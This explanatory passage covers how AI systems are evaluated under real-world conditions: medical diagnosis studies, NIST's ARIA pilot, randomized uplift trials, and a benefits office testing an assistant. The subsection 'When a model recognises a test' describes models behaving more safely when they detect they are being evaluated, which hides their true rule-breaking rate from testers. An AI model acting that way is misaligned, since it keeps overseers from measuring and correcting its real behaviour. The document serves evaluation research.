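The three models in the Oxford study were state of the art in late 2024 and are now old, but more medical knowledge alone could not have raised their diagnosis scores much. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 29 standard cases. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions worth considering along the way. If newer systems serve the public better, it is probably because they conduct conversations better.

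No one appears to have repeated the Oxford design with current models, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed. The closest large study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chat agents built on Gemini models. The users described their own symptoms. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a diagnosis. Two used the standard questions doctors learn in training, and two made up their own.

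The researchers checked the agents against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health professional. An agent was counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five. Agents that asked standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time and those that asked their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The four interviewing agents were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let users lead.

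Because the agents were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that a proper interview recovers facts that patients would otherwise leave out. It doesn't address the other half of the Oxford problem, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, not what users concluded from it or did next. Their result should therefore be compared with the 65% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which a model named a relevant condition, not with the 34.5%. Even that comparison is rough, since the illnesses and the marking were different.

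The SymptomAI study also compared the agents with doctors. In 517 cases, doctors read the transcripts and wrote their own lists of diagnoses, and other doctors marked all the lists without knowing who had written them. When only one of the two had the right answer, it was the agent about 2.6 times as often as the doctor. But doctors normally question and examine a patient before making a diagnosis, and these doctors could only read another interviewer's transcripts.

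*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also found that interviewing users helped. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. Some participants got an ordinary chatbot, and others got one of two agents that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more thorough, better suited to each patient, and about equally safe. Participants with an agent more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but they answered the survey right after the chat, so the study does not show whether their appointments went better.

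*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account and a written-up clinical case. Most benchmarks start from the written-up case, so they skip the step where the Oxford participants struggled. The paper instead checks whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency when facts are missing and leaves a usable note for the clinician who takes over. These checks are sensible, and they are cheap because they need no human users, but without users they can't show whether a patient understood the advice.

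### People with medical training

Access to a model can make people better at diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the answer and none of the others did.

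Unlike the members of the public in the Oxford study, the students were given cases already in clinical form, so they didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention, and they knew enough to judge the reply. The result may not apply to practising doctors, who would have started from a higher baseline. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence on clinicians in realistic settings as limited and mixed, with conflicting results from early randomized trials.

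Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a measure that puts such studies on the same footing. They define a system's *utility* as the change it makes in what a person can achieve:

utility = result with the system − result without it

In the Oxford study, the models' utility was −12.5 points at best (34.5 − 47) for naming a condition and about zero for choosing the level of care. For the rheumatology students, it was +45.1 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the outcomes separate instead of averaging them. They also want a later measurement without the system, to see whether people have learned something or become dependent, but none of these studies included one.

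### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft announced scores for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

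Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how the simulation worked in an earlier version:

1. The system or physician reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. At each turn they ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, it invents a result that fits the case.
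4. Another model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
5. Software estimates the bill, at $300 a visit plus listed prices for the tests.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.

This is a much better test than exam questions, because a diagnostician has to decide what information to seek. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also marked 112 of the final diagnoses and disagreed with the marking model on five, and in four of those the model had been too strict. The newest 56 cases stayed hidden during development, which gave some protection against contamination.

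The simulation leaves out the patient. The Gatekeeper answers from a complete file, in clinical language, even when the question is about the patient's history. A real patient might forget a symptom, or describe the worst headache of their life only as "terrible". Nobody receives treatment, so there are no outcomes to measure. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. References alone raised their score by 14 points on the hard cases, so colleagues might have raised it further.

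The scores support the claim that MAI-DxO, when given accurate answers to its questions, is better at choosing what to investigate and reaching a diagnosis than individual physicians working under the same rules. The emergency cases make it less likely that this advantage is limited to rare cases. The scores do not show that a clinic using the system would diagnose 80% of its patients correctly or spend less on tests. Reweighting them to match the clinic's mix of cases would not show this either, because real patients would supply the information differently.

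Readers had drawn too much from a similar result before. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release for another study in *Science*. The press release said a model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

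Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The company has not given a start date.

### Results from working clinics

The same Boston hospital tested a rival system, Google's AMIE, in a primary care practice between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). In earlier simulations with trained actors as patients, AMIE had matched or beaten primary care doctors at diagnosis.

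In the clinic study, 100 adults had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent (but not emergency) appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Eight weeks later, researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

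Independent clinicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were safe and appropriate, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's laboratory performance therefore carried over reasonably well for diagnosis and less well for deciding what to do next, which was also the models' weaker area in the Oxford study.

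The 90% is probably a little too high. The doctors had seen AMIE's list before they made their own diagnosis, and their diagnosis may have shaped what went into the records. Microsoft's planned comparison with independent assessments would avoid this problem. The 90% is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for 100 patients runs from about 83% to 94%.

A physician watched every AMIE chat live and never had to stop one, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The same physician spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so misunderstandings like those of the Oxford participants were unlikely to cause harm. The study left out people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. It shows that AMIE can work in a clinic under close supervision, but without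 a control group it can't show whether patients did better because of it.

Other tools have done well in development and then disappointed in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe the records company Epic's widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After strong internal results, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. An older example is Google's retinal screening software. In the laboratory, it read eye photographs about as well as specialists, but when nurses began using it in clinics in Thailand, poor lighting made some photographs unusable and slow internet connections delayed the results. The algorithm did not cause these problems, and no test of it would have revealed them.

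### Choosing what to test

Testers can study a model alone, a person using the model, or the whole service around them. Trials of a person using a model randomize people, not prompts, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. For the benefits office, the choices look like this:

| What the office tests | How | What it would still not know |
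|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone | Staff paste in questions and mark the answers | Whether claimants ask complete questions and understand the replies |
| A claimant using the assistant | Claimants ask their own questions, then say what they would do | Whether caseworkers deal with referrals in time |
| The whole service | The office follows claims, missed payments and phone calls | Which part of the service caused any change |

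The 91% and five of the office's six limits belong in the top row. Only the last limit, that 90% of claimants should know what to do next, is about claimants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 85% of claimants include every fact the assistant needs, that it answers 91% of those questions correctly, and that 90% of the people who get a correct answer then do the right thing. If everyone else goes wrong, about 70% of claimants (0.85 × 0.91 × 0.90) will do the right thing. If 75% already manage with the guidance pages alone, the assistant would leave people worse off, even though its answers to complete questions meet the 90% limit.

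The office therefore needs a figure for claimants who have only the guidance pages. It should also check what claimants would do instead of asking whether they feel sure, since someone who has misread a deadline may still feel sure.

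## Testing in the field and after release

So far the benefits office has tested its assistant only on questions that caseworkers wrote and staff pasted in. The table below lists several methods that come closer to actual use. Methods lower in the table generally reveal more about real conditions but expose more people to a system's mistakes.

| Method | What it adds | Main cost | What it still misses |
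|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded requests | Users' own wording and mix of questions | Removing personal details; marking | How users react to the new system's answers |
| Silent running beside staff | Current requests, with staff answers for comparison | Marking two sets of answers | The same, since users never see the output |
| Field test with recruited users | Follow-up questions and misunderstandings | Recruiting people; reviewing conversations | The pressures on people with a real problem |
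| Randomized trial | What people would achieve without the system | Often hundreds of participants | Other kinds of user; later versions |
| Staged release | Real users acting on real answers | Close review; some harm if the system fails | Rare errors and slow effects |
| Monitoring | Changes after release | Staff time for as long as the system is in use | Errors that nobody samples or reports |

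### Replaying recorded requests

The office's plan to put 1,000 past enquiries to the assistant is an example of replay. Staff can repeat it whenever the supplier changes the product, and no claimant sees the answers. But they have to decide which date's rules apply, because if benefit rates rose in April, an answer that was right in March may now be wrong.

Replay works best for the first message in a conversation. Suppose a caseworker asked a claimant how many children lived at home, and the claimant replied "two". If the assistant asks about savings instead, the recorded reply makes no sense. Staff could score only the assistant's first answer, or ask a colleague to play the claimant after that. A language model could play the claimant more cheaply, but in the Oxford study of medical advice, simulated patients poorly predicted the difficulties real people had.

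### When a model recognises a test

Replay also helps with a problem that mainly affects safety tests of advanced models. A model may recognise a test from clues such as invented names, an unusually neat dilemma or a tool that returns implausible data. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with real users, the test makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, testers will see a rate of 0.8%. Running more conversations of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.8% but would not bring the figure closer to 4%.

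Researchers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by mixing test transcripts with real conversations and asking the model to tell them apart. Leading models have done clearly better than chance. Researchers can also count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this misses any recognition the model does not write down. Neither measure shows whether recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. To find that out, researchers have to vary the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same, and compare what the model does.

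Some developers replay real conversations, with personal details removed, partly to avoid this problem. Everything before the new model's reply came from actual use, so it contains fewer clues that the model is being tested than an invented scenario does. Such clues can return when the model uses tools, because testers have to imitate the user's files or accounts. Replay also tends to miss rare situations, which testers may have to invent.

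### NIST's ARIA pilot

Replay involves no live users. NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combined fixed prompts with two kinds of test that involve them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application handled one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning travel. The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

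The pilot had three levels of testing, and NIST (2025) published the materials for each:

- Model testing used fixed prompts to check claimed abilities. There were three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel. One travel prompt asked how the advice would change for a friend in a wheelchair.
- Red teaming asked people to make the applications break their rules. Withholding permitted information counted as a violation, as did revealing prohibited information.
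- Field testing asked people to pursue their own interests, such as a trip they might take, until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with seven annotators' assessments of 508 conversations. In 111 of 964 initial judgements on rule violations, the annotator could not tell whether the application had broken a rule.

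The researchers combined the results in *measurement trees*. Individual ratings are at the bottom of a tree, and each point above summarises the points directly below it by a stated rule. ARIA converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. For red teaming and field testing, the score is the average of the annotators' and users' scores. Model testing has only an annotators' score. The overall score is the highest score among the three levels.

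| Risk score | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing: annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because they had different tasks. Comparing each application's results across the types of test is more informative. The travel planner looked almost faultless on fixed prompts, but its risk score was more than three times as high in field testing. The meal planner did badly on fixed prompts and much better with people.

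Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may have handled isolated automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The prompts lend some support to the last two reasons. Two of the eight begin "Actually, this is what I meant", as if the conversation were already under way. An application that received one of these on its own would have had little context for working out what the user was correcting.

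The television results show why users' reports are not enough. The typical field tester reported no spoilers, a score of 0.0, while annotators scored rule violations in field testing at 3.26. Someone who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as a claimant may not recognise a wrong deadline.

The choice of summary rule also affected the scores. ARIA took the median of field testers' answers, which gave the television application a user score of 5.00. The mean of the same five questionnaire items is 3.33, which would have lowered the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55 and made red teaming the riskiest level instead of field testing. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from eight prompts. The average of its three levels is 4.16. Readers can see these choices in a tree and recalculate the scores.

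The pilot is too small to rank products or to estimate how often tests with fixed prompts give misleading results. NIST had designed field testing around a "large number of human interactions", and the pilot's 19 testers fall well short of that. The published scores also lack uncertainty intervals. Still, the pilot gives reason not to assume that laboratory results are always too optimistic.

### The FRAME proposal

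Schwartz and Waters (2026), two of ARIA's designers, want to run field tests with thousands of people. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, they propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Sponsors would pay for shared tests of commercial systems, so that each organisation would not have to build its own.

Members of a remote panel would work through realistic scenarios and report what they did, including when they ignored the system, corrected its output or gave up. Software would run the same scenarios with scripted prompts. People and a language model would then categorise both sets of conversations by the same rules. This design could separate the effects of human use from those of scoring, which are easy to confuse. If panel members and scripts get different results from the same scorer, the difference probably comes from how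 people use the system. Any difference between the human and model scores for the same conversation comes from the scoring.

FRAME would publish measures such as how much rework a system causes and which groups need extra effort to get the same result. The March 2026 paper is a plan and reports no results. Even a large panel would not fully reproduce actual use, because its members would work on set scenarios with little at stake. Much of the evidence would also depend on people noticing and reporting their own difficulties, and the spoiler results suggest they may not.

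### Randomized trials and uplift

A field test shows what people do with a system, but a buyer also needs to know what they would have done without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly decide who gets access to AI. These are the main design rules:

- Measure people's expertise and experience with AI before assigning them, and balance the groups on both.
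- Give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, a clearer layout could explain the result.
- Keep the same model version throughout, and track who actually uses AI in each group.
- Judge both groups' work by the same criteria, using markers who do not know which group produced it.
- Register the plan in advance, and look for harms such as over-reliance in both groups.
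- For a new claim about AI's effects, require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI had no effect.

The stricter threshold requires larger trials. Suppose AI improves people's results by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial needs about 175 people per group at the usual threshold and about 300 at the stricter one. Testing whether the effect differs between novices and experts takes roughly four times as many people.

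Tracking use matters because people don't always follow their group assignment. Suppose 80% of claimants who use an assistant take the right next step, compared with 60% of those who don't. Suppose also that a quarter of the group with access ignore the assistant, and a quarter of the control group use an equally good chatbot elsewhere. Then 75% of the access group and 65% of the control group would take the right next step, a difference of 10 points instead of 20. Under the guidelines, this comparison of the groups as assigned, known as *intention to treat*, is the main result. It suits the benefits office, which can offer claimants an assistant but cannot make them use it or stop them using another.

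Random assignment cannot correct for who joins a trial, as METR's second developer trial showed. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore state which people, task, system and period a result applies to.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. The guidelines also have no lighter version, on the grounds that strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. This reasoning justifies caution about a weaker trial, but a small organisation could still learn something from 100 people per group if it reported the wide interval.

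Researchers often call these trials *uplift* studies, where uplift means how much a system improves what people can do, but organizations use the term differently. According to the guidelines, RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used the term for help with carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, although a trial may find that a system makes people perform worse.

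NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of its guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term an executive order now requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, so it does not refer only to systems that outperform people.

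### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, the assistant would answer live enquiries alongside caseworkers, but only the caseworkers' answers would go to claimants. This would give the office the human baseline that its card lacks. Caseworkers should not see the assistant's answers, which might influence their own. Marking both answers would take about 20 minutes per enquiry. Staff could save time by marking only the enquiries where the two answers differed, but they would then miss any mistake that both made.

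In a staged release, a small share of users get the system first, and the organisation expands access only if the results meet limits it has set in advance. If the assistant made costly errors at the laboratory rate of 2.3%, a first stage of 100 answers would have a 90% chance of including at least one, and a stage of 300 would almost certainly include one. Staff would need to check every answer quickly enough to contact the claimant before a deadline passed.

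The office should choose at random which visitors see the assistant. Volunteers are likely to be more confident with computers than other claimants, so their results could overstate how well the assistant works for claimants in general. Random selection would also create a comparison group.

A trial period tests a tool only if someone measures the outcome. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a leading law firm whose lawyers piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring productivity.

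### Monitoring after release

Buyers need the right to test a product before and after release. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, until negotiators removed the clause at the last minute. US federal agencies have stronger protection because government rules require them to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and to keep monitoring it after deployment. Other buyers have to put such rights in the contract.

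Complaints would miss many of the assistant's costly errors, so staff should check a random sample of answers. Checking 100 answers a month at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours.

Even so, the office would be slow to detect changes with a sample of that size. Suppose it investigates whenever it finds four or more costly errors in a month. If the true rate is at its 1% limit, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate triples to 3%, the office has a 35% chance of noticing in the first month and a 73% chance of noticing within three months. Sampling more of the complex questions, where most costly errors occurred in the test, would help, but staff would then have to reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

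Responsibility for monitoring is often unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as future work. The office could state in its contract who keeps the conversations, who investigates an error and how soon the supplier must report a change.

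### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, using a model is nearly the same as testing it. The model predicts a storm's path and strength, forecasters use the prediction, and within days they can compare it with what the storm did. The model can't have trained on the answer, because it makes the prediction before the outcome is known. Different models also forecast the same storms, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

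Google DeepMind's model has built up such a record during the 2026 season. This kind of record is much stronger evidence of how a model performs in real use than a score on past storms alone.

It still covers only one season, and multiple forecasts of the same storm are not independent results. It measures forecast accuracy, not whether people who received the forecasts left in time.

The benefits office cannot fully copy this arrangement. Forecasters can observe a storm's path directly, but the office may never learn that a claimant missed a payment. It can still keep a dated record of the assistant's answers and follow up a random sample of claimants some months later.

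### Writing field results back into the card

Suppose the office replays 1,000 past enquiries and then runs a field trial with 600 volunteers. It randomly gives 300 of them the assistant and the other 300 only the guidance pages. Each volunteer asks about their own situation and says what they would do next. A caseworker then checks the plan and corrects any mistake. Staff add the results beside the original ones:

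| Entry | Laboratory test | Replay | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2–4 November 2026 | 9–20 November 2026 | 23 November–4 December 2026 |
| System | As in the technology part | No known change | No known change |
| Questions | 400, by caseworkers | 1,000 past enquiries, drawn at random; 300 complex | Volunteers' own |
| Right answers | 91% (88% to 94%) | 85.5% (83.2% to 87.5%) | Not marked |
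| Costly errors | 2.3% (1.2% to 4.2%) | 2.9% (2.0% to 4.1%) | Not marked |
| Costly errors, complex questions | 7% (3% to 14%) | 8% (5% to 12%) | Not marked |
| Right next step | Not measured | Not measured | 76% with the assistant (71% to 80%); 72% without |

Staff should keep the laboratory result, because it is still a correct record of that test. They should also confirm the version and settings each time, so that nobody mistakes the effect of an update for the effect of the new questions.

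The card should explain the difference as far as the data allow. In the replay, 30% of the questions were complex, compared with 25% in the laboratory test. Reweighting the laboratory results for that mix gives an accuracy of 90%, so the mix accounts for one point of the fall. The other 4.5 points come from lower accuracy on both kinds of question: 93% instead of 96% on routine ones, and 68% instead of 76% on complex ones. Staff should read the wrong answers to find out why. If many of the enquiries left out an important fact, the next laboratory test should include questions like that.

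The card should also compare each result with the office's limits. The assistant has now missed four of the six: overall accuracy, both limits on costly errors, and the share of claimants who know what to do next. Staff have not yet tested the other two, which cover consistency over five tries and questions outside the guidance. The field trial also does not show that the assistant is better than the guidance pages, because the interval for the four-point difference runs from about −3 to 11.

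If the supplier releases an improved version, staff can repeat the laboratory test and the replay before asking any more claimants to take part. They should not subtract 5.5 points from the new laboratory score, because the new version may handle incomplete questions better, or it may improve only on the tidy ones that caseworkers write.
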